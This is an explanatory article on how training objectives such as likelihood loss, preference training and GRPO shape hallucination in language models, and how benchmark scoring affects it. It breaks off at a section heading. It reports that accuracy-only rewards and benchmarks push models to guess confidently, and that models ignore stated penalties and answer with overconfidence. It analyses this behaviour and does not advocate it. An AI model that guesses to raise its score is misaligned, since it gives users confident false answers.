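# How the mix of training objectives affects hallucination in large language models, and how hallucination is measured

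## Hallucination and the losses that train a language model

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it draws one. The text is usually fluent even when the model lacks reliable information on the subject, so the model sometimes gives a specific, confident and wrong answer, which researchers call a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

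How often a model hallucinates depends partly on its training objectives, which are the losses that training lowers and the rewards that it raises. Developers nearly always use several objectives. A model's objective composition is the set of losses and rewards they choose, the weight they give each one, and the order in which they use them.

### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is false, or that its source material does not support. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) calls the first kind a factuality hallucination and the second a faithfulness hallucination. A wrong birthday for Kalai is a factuality hallucination, and checking it takes outside knowledge. The survey's example of a faithfulness hallucination is a summary that puts the origin of the Nile in the mountain ranges of central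 Africa, when the user's passage puts it in the Great Lakes region of central Africa. Checking the summary takes only the passage.

A statement can fail one test and pass the other. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a document in which the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars. If a model has to answer from the document and answers "Paris", its answer is factually correct but still a hallucination, because it contradicts the document.

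Bang and colleagues also want to judge claims made without a source document against the model's training data rather than the world. By their definition, a model that describes a nonexistent Hong Kong bookstore hallucinates, but a model whose data ends in September 2023 does not when it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Games, even though that answer was false by the end of 2024. They separate the two because invention and stale knowledge need different remedies. Abstaining prevents the invented bookstore but adds no facts about the Paris Games. Outsiders can rarely search a model's training data, so *HalluLens* assumes that Wikipedia is in the data and that made-up entities are not. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) also separates hallucination from factuality in this way. The choice of definition matters less for the theory of hallucination,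 because training data that contains only truths cannot support a false claim. Kalai and colleagues use this to apply their lower bound on errors after pretraining to both definitions.

Many papers divide hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic, but they define "extrinsic" differently. "Intrinsic" fairly consistently means a conflict with the input. In the older work that Huang and colleagues summarise, "extrinsic" means unverifiable from the source. In *HalluLens* it means inconsistent with the training data, and in Kalai and colleagues it means contrary to either the training data or external reality.

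Some papers also count reasoning errors as hallucinations. Huang and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly reduces 2x + 3 = 11 to 2x = 8 and then concludes that x = 3. Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026), in *Forward versus Backward*, apply the term to wrong solutions of grade-school arithmetic problems. Kalai and colleagues include miscounting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* also includes reasoning failures, but reserves the narrower term "confabulation" for answers given without enough knowledge, which tend to change arbitrarily between samples.

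Reasoning errors are worth separating from invented facts because more careful work can fix them. The equation 2x = 8 contains everything needed to solve it, but no amount of care will produce a stranger's birthday. "I don't know" is a sensible answer to the birthday question and an odd one to the equation, so a training method that reduces arithmetic mistakes may do nothing for invented facts. Faulty reasoning can also cause factual errors, however. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, examined 200 factual question-answering cases that DeepSeek-V3 got right and its reasoning-trained counterpart DeepSeek-R1 got wrong, and traced most of the failures to incorrect reasoning steps.

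### Abstention and calibration

An abstention is a response that declines to answer, such as "I don't know". A model that can abstain may respond to a factual question with a correct answer, an error or an abstention. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a short companion to the paper by Kalai and colleagues, ranks errors as worse than abstentions. Much of the disagreement about hallucination concerns how training trades off these three outcomes.

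Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. For example, a weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage, even if the forecasts are vague. A language model's confidence can mean the probability it assigns to an answer or a percentage it states in words, and the two can differ.

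A well-calibrated model can still hallucinate often. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* gives two extreme cases. A model that is always wrong and states 0% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated but hallucinates every time. A model that is always right but also states 0% confidence has the worst possible calibration and never hallucinates. Calibration provides the information a model needs to abstain at the right moments, but whether it does so depends on its training.

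This section uses one example to compare the objectives. A user asks a model what year an obscure nineteenth-century botanist died. The model's best guess is 1874, and across many questions where it is equally unsure, its best guess is right 30% of the time. It can answer "1874" or abstain.

### The formulas

Pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, uses the likelihood loss, also called cross-entropy. For a model $\hat p$ and texts $x$ from the training distribution $p$,

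$$\mathcal{L}(\hat p)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[-\log \hat p(x)\right].$$

A text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the loss splits into one penalty per token. The penalty is 0 if the model gave the actual next token a probability of 1, about 0.7 for a probability of 1/2, and about 4.6 for 1/100. No term in the formula depends on whether the text is true. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same loss to chosen example responses, and distillation is SFT on text written by a stronger model.

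Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses "post-training" for everything after pretraining. A large part of it starts from comparisons. Raters see two responses to a prompt and pick one, and a separate network, the reward model $r$, learns to score responses so that the gap between two scores predicts the choice. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that raters prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Developers then train the language model, now called the policy $\pi_\theta$, to maximise

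$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\right].$$

The second term is a penalty for drift. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the policy matches a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the SFT model, and grows as the two part ways; $\beta$ sets the price. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for paying it. The reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it learned from, and an unpenalised policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers, which destroys output diversity (how much a model's answers vary when someone samples the same question many times). The best possible policy for this objective has a simple form:

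$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Each response's new probability is proportional to its probability under the reference model multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the response's reward.

Rafailov and colleagues turned this equation round. If the best policy follows from the reward, then the reward follows from the policy, up to a constant that cancels whenever two responses to the same prompt are compared. So there is no need for a separate reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$ with the loss

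$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Each fraction measures how much a response's probability has changed since training began. The loss falls as the preferred response's fraction grows relative to the rejected one's, and pairs that the model still ranks wrongly get the largest updates. Because the loss depends only on how the two fractions compare, it can fall even while the preferred response becomes less probable, provided that the rejected one's probability drops faster. DPO is much easier to run than the two-step procedure, and *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes it as a standard alternative for open-weight models.

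Reasoning RL, the reinforcement learning behind models that write out their working, usually dispenses with raters. The model reasons, gives a final answer, and earns a reward of 1 if the answer checks as correct and 0 if it does not. The common algorithm is group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question it samples a group of $G$ outputs $o_1,\dots,o_G$, scores them with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and grades each one against its siblings:

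$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

This number is the advantage. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\Big\{\min\!\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\hat A_i\big)-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]\Big\}\right],$$

where $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ under the updated model divided by its probability when the model sampled it. Outputs that beat the group average become more probable, the others less so, and the clipping removes the incentive to move any token far in one update. The older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network of comparable size to estimate what reward to expect; GRPO uses the group average, which is cheaper. The original experiments sampled 64 outputs per question and scored them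 with a trained reward model, where much later work simply checks the answer.

*DeepSeekMath* also shows that these methods all adjust the log-probability of tokens in some text, but differ in where the text comes from and in the size and sign of the adjustment. SFT uses text from a fixed collection and always raises the log-probability, with the same weight. DPO raises the log-probability of one response and lowers that of another, and in the *DeepSeekMath* comparison both responses come from the model as it was before DPO. GRPO raises or lowers the log-probability of text that the current model has just produced.

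### What each objective does with the botanist

Suppose 80% of the SFT examples on questions this obscure give an answer and 20% abstain, and the model gives its best guess whenever it answers. The figures below are calculated from the formulas, not measured. Both preference rows start from the likelihood row, with $\beta=1$, and the last row has no drift penalty.

| Objective | Right year | Wrong year | Abstains |
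|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood loss | 24% | 56% | 20% |
| Preference loss, raters pick the confident year 80% of the time | 28% | 66% | 6% |
| Preference loss, raters look the year up | 19% | 44% | 37% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 30% | 70% | 0% |

The likelihood loss trains a model to reproduce the mix of responses in its data. If 20% of the example responses to such questions are abstentions, the loss is lowest when the model abstains 20% of the time, whether or not it knows the botanist. The table also somewhat overstates how often the model would be right. A calibrated model that samples from its own probabilities would give 1874 in only 30% of its answers and other years in the rest, so roughly one answer in ten would be right instead of three. Because the model copies its examples, better examples produce better behaviour. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*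 (2024) found that a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tend to mirror the responses attached to unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data. Relabelling those examples "I don't know" can shift the model's behaviour on new unfamiliar questions in the same way.

Training on likelihood teaches a model to copy its training text, which is also why researchers want other objectives. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. They want a model to recognize the misconception without asserting it in half of its replies about it.

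Preference training can make a model more or less likely to answer, depending on what its raters prefer. Suppose the raters do not check dates and prefer "1874" to "I don't know" four times out of five. Under Bradley–Terry, this multiplies the odds of answering by four, from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1. If the raters instead look the year up and prefer it only when it is right, which is 30% of the time, the odds fall to 12 to 7. The size of the shift depends on the drift penalty. At $\beta=0.1$, the value that Nikazad and Ramanujan use, the same two sets of raters would push a fully trained model to odds of about four million to one in favour of answering and to one answer in roughly 1,200, respectively. Real training stops well short of these extremes, but a modest preference among raters can still lead the model to answer, or decline to answer, almost every time.

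Preference training may reduce some hallucinations and increase others. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that preference methods, including DPO, have reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Raters can recognise these errors, but few would recognise a wrong death date for a minor botanist. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that a reward that favours length and confidence over accuracy moves the model toward detailed fabrication.

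With a right-or-wrong reward the raters drop out and the arithmetic is short: guessing earns 0.3 on average and abstaining earns 0. The size of the 0.3 hardly matters. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* proves that under any grading of this type abstention is never the best response, since some answer always has a chance above zero of being right. (Points off for errors would change the sum.)

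GRPO penalizes abstentions as much as wrong answers when the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Suppose that in a group of ten outputs, two give the right year, six give a wrong one and two abstain. The mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each right answer gets an advantage of +2 and each wrong answer or abstention gets −0.5. If no output in the group is right, all the advantages are zero and nothing changes. An abstention therefore never gets a positive advantage. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning lowers the tendency to abstain, even on unanswerable questions.

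### Ways of combining objectives

Hardly any deployed model has a single objective, and "mixing objectives" covers four different operations.

Developers can add terms inside one loss, for instance

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{likelihood}},$$

so that every update is a compromise between the two, at a rate set by $\lambda$.

Developers can also apply the objectives in stages. According to Hu and colleagues, SFT followed by reinforcement learning is the dominant recipe for reasoning models. They date it to DeepSeek-R1, whose developers found that reinforcement learning alone trained slowly and produced badly formatted text in mixed languages. When objectives are applied in stages, the earlier one affects later training only through the starting point it provides and any penalty for drifting from that point. The order therefore matters for abstention.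 GRPO learns from responses the model samples, so rewarding "I don't know" has practically no effect if an earlier stage has made that response extremely rare.

Training objectives can also be mixed by changing the preference pairs while keeping the loss formula the same. Nikazad and Ramanujan build one set of pairs from correct and incorrect solutions to a problem, and another from correct and incorrect verdicts (PASS or FAIL) on a proposed answer. They apply the same DPO loss to both sets, with adjustable weights. Their main experiments put all the weight on one set or the other, so they compare the two sets but don't test a mixture.

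Finally, several terms can go into one reward. Li and Ng split the model's reasoning into $N$ sentences $z_1,\dots,z_N$ and have another language model compare each with reference evidence, scoring it 1 if the evidence supports it, 0 if the evidence is neutral and −1 if the evidence contradicts it. The total is

$$R(y)=R_{\mathrm{answer}}(y)+\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}R_{\mathrm{factuality}}(z_j),$$

with $R_{\mathrm{answer}}$ equal to 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The terms merge into one number before the algorithm uses them, and quite different outputs can tie. A right answer reached through nothing but contradicted sentences scores 0, the same as an abstention after neutral ones. A wrong answer after fully supported reasoning scores 1, the same as a right answer after neutral reasoning. Li and Ng therefore add a correction at the level of single sentences: a contradicted sentence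 in an output with a positive advantage gets a push downward, and a supported sentence in an output with a negative advantage gets a push upward.

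## How hallucination is scored, and the view that accuracy scoring rewards guessing

A grader, usually another language model, scores a model's factual answers by marking each response as right, wrong or abstained. Most published hallucination figures are ratios of those three counts. Researchers use different ratios, and the choice of ratio can change which of two models looks more truthful.

### Two models, one test

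The table compares two invented models on the same 100 questions. Model A answers 60 correctly and 30 wrongly, and abstains on 10. Model B answers 32 correctly and 18 wrongly, and abstains on 50. In the table, $c$, $w$ and $a$ are the numbers of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and $N=c+w+a$. The last two rows depend on each model's stated confidence, which is explained below.

| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B | Better |
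|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | $c/N$ | 60% | 32% | A |
| Wrong answers, share of all questions | $w/N$ | 30% | 18% | B |
| Wrong answers, share of questions not answered correctly | $w/(w+a)$ | 75% | 26% | B |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | $c/(c+w)$ | 67% | 64% | A |
| Penalised score, $L=1$ | $(c-Lw)/N$ | 0.30 | 0.14 | A |
| Penalised score, $L=3$ | $(c-Lw)/N$ | −0.30 | −0.22 | B |
| Expected calibration error | below | 0.07 | 0 | B |
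| Brier score | below | 0.07 | 0.23 | A |

The penalised score subtracts an error penalty of $L$ points for each wrong answer. The two models tie at $L=7/3$, and Model B leads at any higher $L$.

The second and third rows are both called "hallucination rate". The third comes from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 questions from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The benchmark also has a category for partly correct answers, which is added to the denominator. This rate measures how readily a model guesses when it doesn't have the answer, and it is much higher than the share of all questions answered wrongly. *AA-Omniscience* reported a hallucination rate of 81% for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, with an accuracy of 39%, so the model was wrong on about 49% of all questions.

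The denominator in the third row also shrinks as a model learns. If Model A learned the ten answers it now lacks, its accuracy would rise to 70% and it would make no new mistakes, but its hallucination rate by this definition would rise from 75% to 100%. The fraction $w/N$ is the right measure of how often a user will get a false answer, while accuracy on attempted questions is more useful for deciding whether to believe an answer the model has already given.

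Expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score use stated confidence. To compute the ECE, a tester sorts $n$ answers into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. The Brier score compares each confidence $p_i$ with $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl\lvert \mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m\bigr\rvert,\qquad \mathrm{Brier}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2 .$$

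Lower is better for both. Suppose Model A's stated confidence is 90% on 60 of its 90 answers, of which 57 are right, and 20% on the other 30, of which 3 are right. Model B's stated confidence is always 64%, and 64% of its answers are right. Model B is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. Model A is slightly miscalibrated in both groups, but its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones very well.

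The Brier score picks up that difference. If an answer has a chance $q$ of being right and the model states $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The first term is zero when the model states its real chance of being right, so stating that chance gives the best (lowest) expected score. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. In the running example of the obscure botanist, the model's best guess of 1874 has a 30% chance of being right, so stating 30% gives an expected score of 0.21 and stating 100% gives 0.70. The second term is small when $q$ is close to 0 or 1, which is where Model A gains. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) scored the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 questions in this way and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

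In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) use the term "discrimination" for the ability that Model B lacks. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for Model B and about 0.93 for Model A. In the studies they reviewed, real models mostly scored between 0.70 and 0.85 on factual questions. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 and a 25% error rate. Cutting its error rate to 5% meant withholding 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the figure was still about 28%.

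However, good discrimination doesn't reduce wrong answers unless the model abstains when its confidence is low. In the example, Model A answers even when its confidence is 20%. If it abstained on those questions, it would have 57 right answers and 3 wrong ones, and would beat Model B on every row of the table except calibration error.

### When answering pays

Under a penalised score, an answer with a chance $q$ of being right earns $q-L(1-q)$ on average, and an abstention earns 0. Answering therefore pays only if

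$$q>\frac{L}{1+L}.$$

With no penalty, guessing 1874 scores 0.3 points on average. The average falls to −0.4 with $L=1$, −1.8 with $L=3$, and −6 with $L=9$. The break-even penalty is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, so "I don't know" is the better response on a test that deducts even half a point for a wrong date.

A tester can also choose the confidence threshold $t$ first and then set the penalty for a wrong answer to $L=t/(1-t)$. Thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues misprints the second of these as 2.) Giving 1 for a correct answer, $t$ for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer has the same effect, because subtracting $t$ from each score and dividing by $1-t$ turns them into 1, 0 and $-L$. For example, if abstaining earns 0.5, a model with a 30% chance of being right expects only 0.3 from guessing, so it does better to abstain.

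The other measures have thresholds too:

- For accuracy the threshold is zero: any guess helps, however wild.
- For the two hallucination rates it is 100%. Any answer with a risk of being wrong makes the expected rate worse, and a model gets a perfect score by never answering.
- For accuracy on attempted questions it is the model's own current average. A model can keep improving by dropping its weakest answers until only its surest one is left.

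A score that combines two measures can still reward guessing. Testers often report F1, the harmonic mean of accuracy and accuracy on attempted questions, which equals $2c/(N+c+w)$. On a long test, a guess raises F1 when its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. Model B has an F1 of 43%, so its threshold is about 21%, and guessing the botanist's date with a 30% chance of being right would raise its score. The same guess would slightly lower Model A's F1 of 63%.

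Some exams have long used penalties of this kind, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) stated the scoring in the prompts of four-option multiple-choice questions. One setting gave 1 point for a right answer and took off 8 for a wrong one; another gave 8 and took off 1. If a refusal scores 0, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 89% in the first setting and 11% in the second. A blind guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right, so in the second setting a model should answer even when it knows nothing about the question.

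### The argument against accuracy scoring

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, which Kalai and the same co-authors published in *Nature* in 2026, argues that hallucination survives post-training partly because accuracy has a zero threshold, so guessing always scores better than abstaining. Developers use benchmark scores to choose among data, architectures and algorithms. Methods that reduce hallucination tend to turn some right answers into abstentions along with the wrong ones, which lowers accuracy and gives developers a reason to leave those methods out. According to the article, the resulting model always acts as if it is taking an exam, guessing when it is unsure.

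Two OpenAI models show the ranking problem on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. Both abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but if a right answer earns a point, a wrong answer loses a point and an abstention scores zero, o4-mini averages −0.56 per question and GPT-5-mini averages −0.05.

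Both models were then told that only correct answers would earn credit, so they should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini now got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, which reversed their order. GPT-5-mini's abstentions dropped from 63.2% to 1.5%. If its other answers stayed the same, it gave about 62 extra answers per 100 questions and got only about 6 of them right. That is a success rate of about 9%, compared with 43% for the answers it gave before being told to guess. Accuracy scoring had penalized GPT-5-mini for withholding guesses that were mostly wrong.

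To show how common such scoring is, the paper lists ten benchmarks taken from four prominent leaderboards in June 2025. They include graduate-level science questions (GPQA), competition mathematics (MATH), software repair (SWE-bench) and a set of 2,500 expert questions called Humanity's Last Exam. Nine of the ten grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, where a language model rates replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions give 5 or 6 to a fair reply that contains hallucinations and 3 or 4 to one that does not help the user solve the problem, so an honest "I don't know" could easily score lower than a reply with hallucinations.

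The survey covers only ten benchmarks, selected for their influence. One of the leaderboards, HELM, belongs to a collection of hundreds of evaluations, and in some of these "unknown" is the correct answer. Several of the ten also test reasoning or instruction-following more than recall, and "I don't know" is not normally a sensible response to a request for a software patch. Still, the survey makes a good case that a cautious model gets little or no credit under the best-known scoring methods.

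Penalised scores have since become more visible. Jackson and colleagues rank models by the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, a penalty of 1. Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai, describe a "net score" with the same weights, which Anthropic used in 2026. A penalty of 1 sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50% on every question, however much harm a mistake would do. It can also give a high rank to a model that never answers. A model that abstained on all 6,000 questions in *AA-Omniscience* would have come fourth out of 36 when the benchmark appeared.

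### Stating the penalty in the question

The *Nature* article proposes an "open rubric", which adds the scoring rule to each question, whereas a closed rubric gives only the question. The rule might be that abstaining earns 75% credit, or that wrong answers lose 3 points. For ordinary accuracy scoring, the added text tells the model to make its best guess. The 2025 preprint gives a practical reason for stating the rule. Without a stated threshold, a model that abstains more scores better when the penalty for errors is high, and one that guesses more scores better when it is low, so developers would have to agree on the penalty before they could agree on a ranking. With a stated threshold, one model can adapt to each penalty and score best at all of them. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. Testers can check it by comparing right and wrong answers across thresholds, without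 asking the model to give its confidence as a percentage.

They also want developers to rewrite the established benchmarks in this way instead of adding new ones. A separate hallucination test leaves the main scores unchanged, and a developer who cares about those scores will still prefer a model that guesses.

The article tests the idea by asking whether each kind of scoring would lead a developer to adopt a simple safeguard. A model answers a question twice, then judges whether its two answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first one; if not, it abstains. The authors ran this on all of SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. (The documentation for their code, *Reproducing the experiments*, lists GPT-5.2 in place of GPT-5.)

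The main results table gives scores at penalties of 0 and 1, from which the number of wrong answers follows. Closed-rubric answers do not depend on the penalty, so the authors collected them once and scored them at each value. The score at $L=0$ is the share right, and the score at $L=1$ is the share right minus the share wrong. The difference between the two is the share wrong. For GPT-5 the scores were 0.49 and 0.05 without the check, so 44% of its answers were wrong. With the check they were 0.42 and 0.28, which leaves 14% wrong. The same subtraction for all four models gives the following, to within about a percentage point:

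| Closed rubric | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

For GPT-5, the check reduced wrong answers by 30 points and right answers by 7. Most users would probably accept that trade, and any penalty above about 0.23 per wrong answer favours it. Accuracy alone reflects only the 7-point loss. The check misses mistakes that a model makes twice, and a quarter of the answers GPT-5 still gave were wrong.

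With open rubrics, the check improved every model's score at every penalty tested (0, 1, 3 and 9). Part of this improvement came from how the models responded to the stated penalty. Without the check, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when given only the question and 0.18 when also told of a penalty of 1. Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 under the same change. The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, in all cases but one.

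Abstaining is pointless at zero penalty, so the authors switched to a procedure in which the model picks the better of its two answers. This raised GPT-5's accuracy from 0.50 to 0.51, but the gain came from a different technique than the one that lowered accuracy under the closed rubric. The switch is possible because an open rubric states the penalty. The table also shows that the check already improves the score under a closed rubric once the penalty is 1, so the penalty alone is enough to make caution worthwhile. Stating the penalty lets the model adjust, so a cautious model doesn't lose points on tests that reward its best guess.

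At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the check, even though they had read the rule. They would have done better to abstain on everything. A penalised score is negative exactly when

$$\frac{c}{c+w}<\frac{L}{1+L},$$

that is, when accuracy on attempted questions is below the threshold. At $L=3$ the rule called for answers only above 75% confidence, and each model was right on less than 75% of the questions it chose to answer. A calibrated model that followed the rule would be right at least 75% of the time on those questions, give or take some luck. The authors read the negative scores as strong overconfidence.

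A model may answer when it should abstain because it overestimates its chances of being correct, or because it answers despite a fair estimate of them. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, separated these causes by asking models for their confidence as well as a decision on whether to answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, at penalties $L$ of 10 and above, they replaced each model's decision with a rule that abstained whenever the stated confidence fell below $L/(1+L)$. Scores rose for all ten models, so their original decisions had not made full use of their stated confidence. But every score stayed below zero, which means the stated confidence was also too high.

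### How far the argument goes

Open rubrics are useful for testing only if models respond to them, and the evidence on this is mixed. Wang and colleagues varied the stated penalty for wrong answers from 0.1 to 100, which hardly changed how often models abstained. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave 11 frontier models penalties of up to 100 on arithmetic, medical and science questions. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of answers wrong, even though a model facing a penalty of 100 should answer only if it is over 99% sure.

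By contrast, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, got models to abstain more often. They told the models that a right answer would score 1 point, a wrong one −1 and abstaining 0.4, so answering is the better choice only when the chance of being right is above 70%. They also asked the models to state their confidence and added principles about truthfulness, but the reward for abstaining had the largest effect. On PopQA, a set of questions about little-known facts, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of questions instead of 97%, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 53% to 36%.

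A model can lower that share by refusing more often, but it may also withhold many right answers. To check for this, Zong and colleagues made the model answer the questions it had abstained on. It had withheld 64% of the answers that would have been wrong and only 19% of those that would have been right. The model abstained selectively, but still too rarely. It was right on about 64% of the questions it answered, below the 70% threshold, so abstaining on everything would have scored higher.

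The studies differ in two ways that might explain the conflict. The two that found a response tested recall of obscure facts, where a model either has the answer or doesn't. The two that found almost none relied mostly on problems that a model can work through, and a model may be less likely to discard an answer it has worked out. The first two also offered credit for abstaining, while the others only threatened a penalty. The two schemes are arithmetically equivalent, but a model may respond to them differently. A small side experiment in the *Nature* article used penalty wording and found similar performance, which makes the difference in questions the likelier explanation. Nobody has yet tested both wordings on both kinds of question.

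A model that follows every stated penalty may still guess freely when none is stated, and users almost never state one. Someone who asks when a botanist died does not add that a wrong year loses 3 points. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* acknowledges that closed rubrics are closer to real use. An open-rubric score measures whether a model can control its guessing, but it is weak evidence of how much the model guesses by default. To measure that, testers still need closed questions, which don't state the penalty, and someone has to choose a penalty that suits the subject.

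Sorting responses into right, wrong and abstained also leaves no category for hedged answers. If a model replies that it isn't sure but the botanist may have died in 1874, some graders would mark the reply wrong and others would count it as an abstention, and neither describes it well. Yona and colleagues would define hallucination as a confident error, so that a properly hedged mistake would not count. The user then keeps the 30% chance of a correct date and gets a warning with it. Hedging every answer would bring the hallucination rate to zero but give the user no information, so Yona and colleagues also ask that each hedge match how unsure the model is about that particular answer, for example how likely it would be to answer differently if asked again. This match is harder to grade than a date. Kalai and colleagues accept that their three categories are incomplete, but defend them as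 an improvement on two.

The largest gap is between the experiment and the claim that accuracy scoring keeps models hallucinating. The experiment shows which scores would favour a consistency check added to a finished model. Nobody compared models trained under different kinds of benchmark. Kalai and colleagues wrote in OpenAI's companion post that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Their claim is about what developers select, and the article does not measure how much benchmark accuracy influences those decisions.

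There is better evidence for a related claim, that rewards during training affect guessing. Mohamadi and colleagues trained versions of one small model on logic puzzles with different penalties for wrong answers. Without a penalty, the model almost never abstained and was wrong about 15% of the time, and with penalties of 1 to 5 it was wrong less than 2% of the time. It is harder to train a single model to follow whatever penalty the prompt states. The one they trained responded only weakly to the stated penalty, and *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), which trains for the same ability, notes that an earlier method failed to learn distinct behaviour at different targets. If developers set training rewards to match the benchmarks, the argument in *Nature* follows quite directly. But a right-or-wrong reward is also the easiest to compute, so developers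 might use it without considering leaderboards.

Yona and colleagues offer another explanation. Models cannot separate their errors from their knowledge well enough, so a more cautious model would withhold many right answers, and companies are often unwilling to accept that. Changing the benchmarks would remove one reason to guess, but caution would still mean losing right answers. The two explanations are compatible, and both probably hold to some degree. GPT-5-mini is hard to explain if guessing is attributed strictly to accuracy scoring, since OpenAI released a model that gave up accuracy on SimpleQA for far fewer errors while accuracy was still the usual headline figure.

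## The benchmarks and how current models do on them

A model's score depends on what testers ask and how they count the answers. Some benchmarks consist of short questions about obscure facts. Others use requests for long answers, tasks based on a supplied document, or unanswerable questions. A good score on one kind of benchmark is weak evidence that the model will do well on the others.

### Short factual questions

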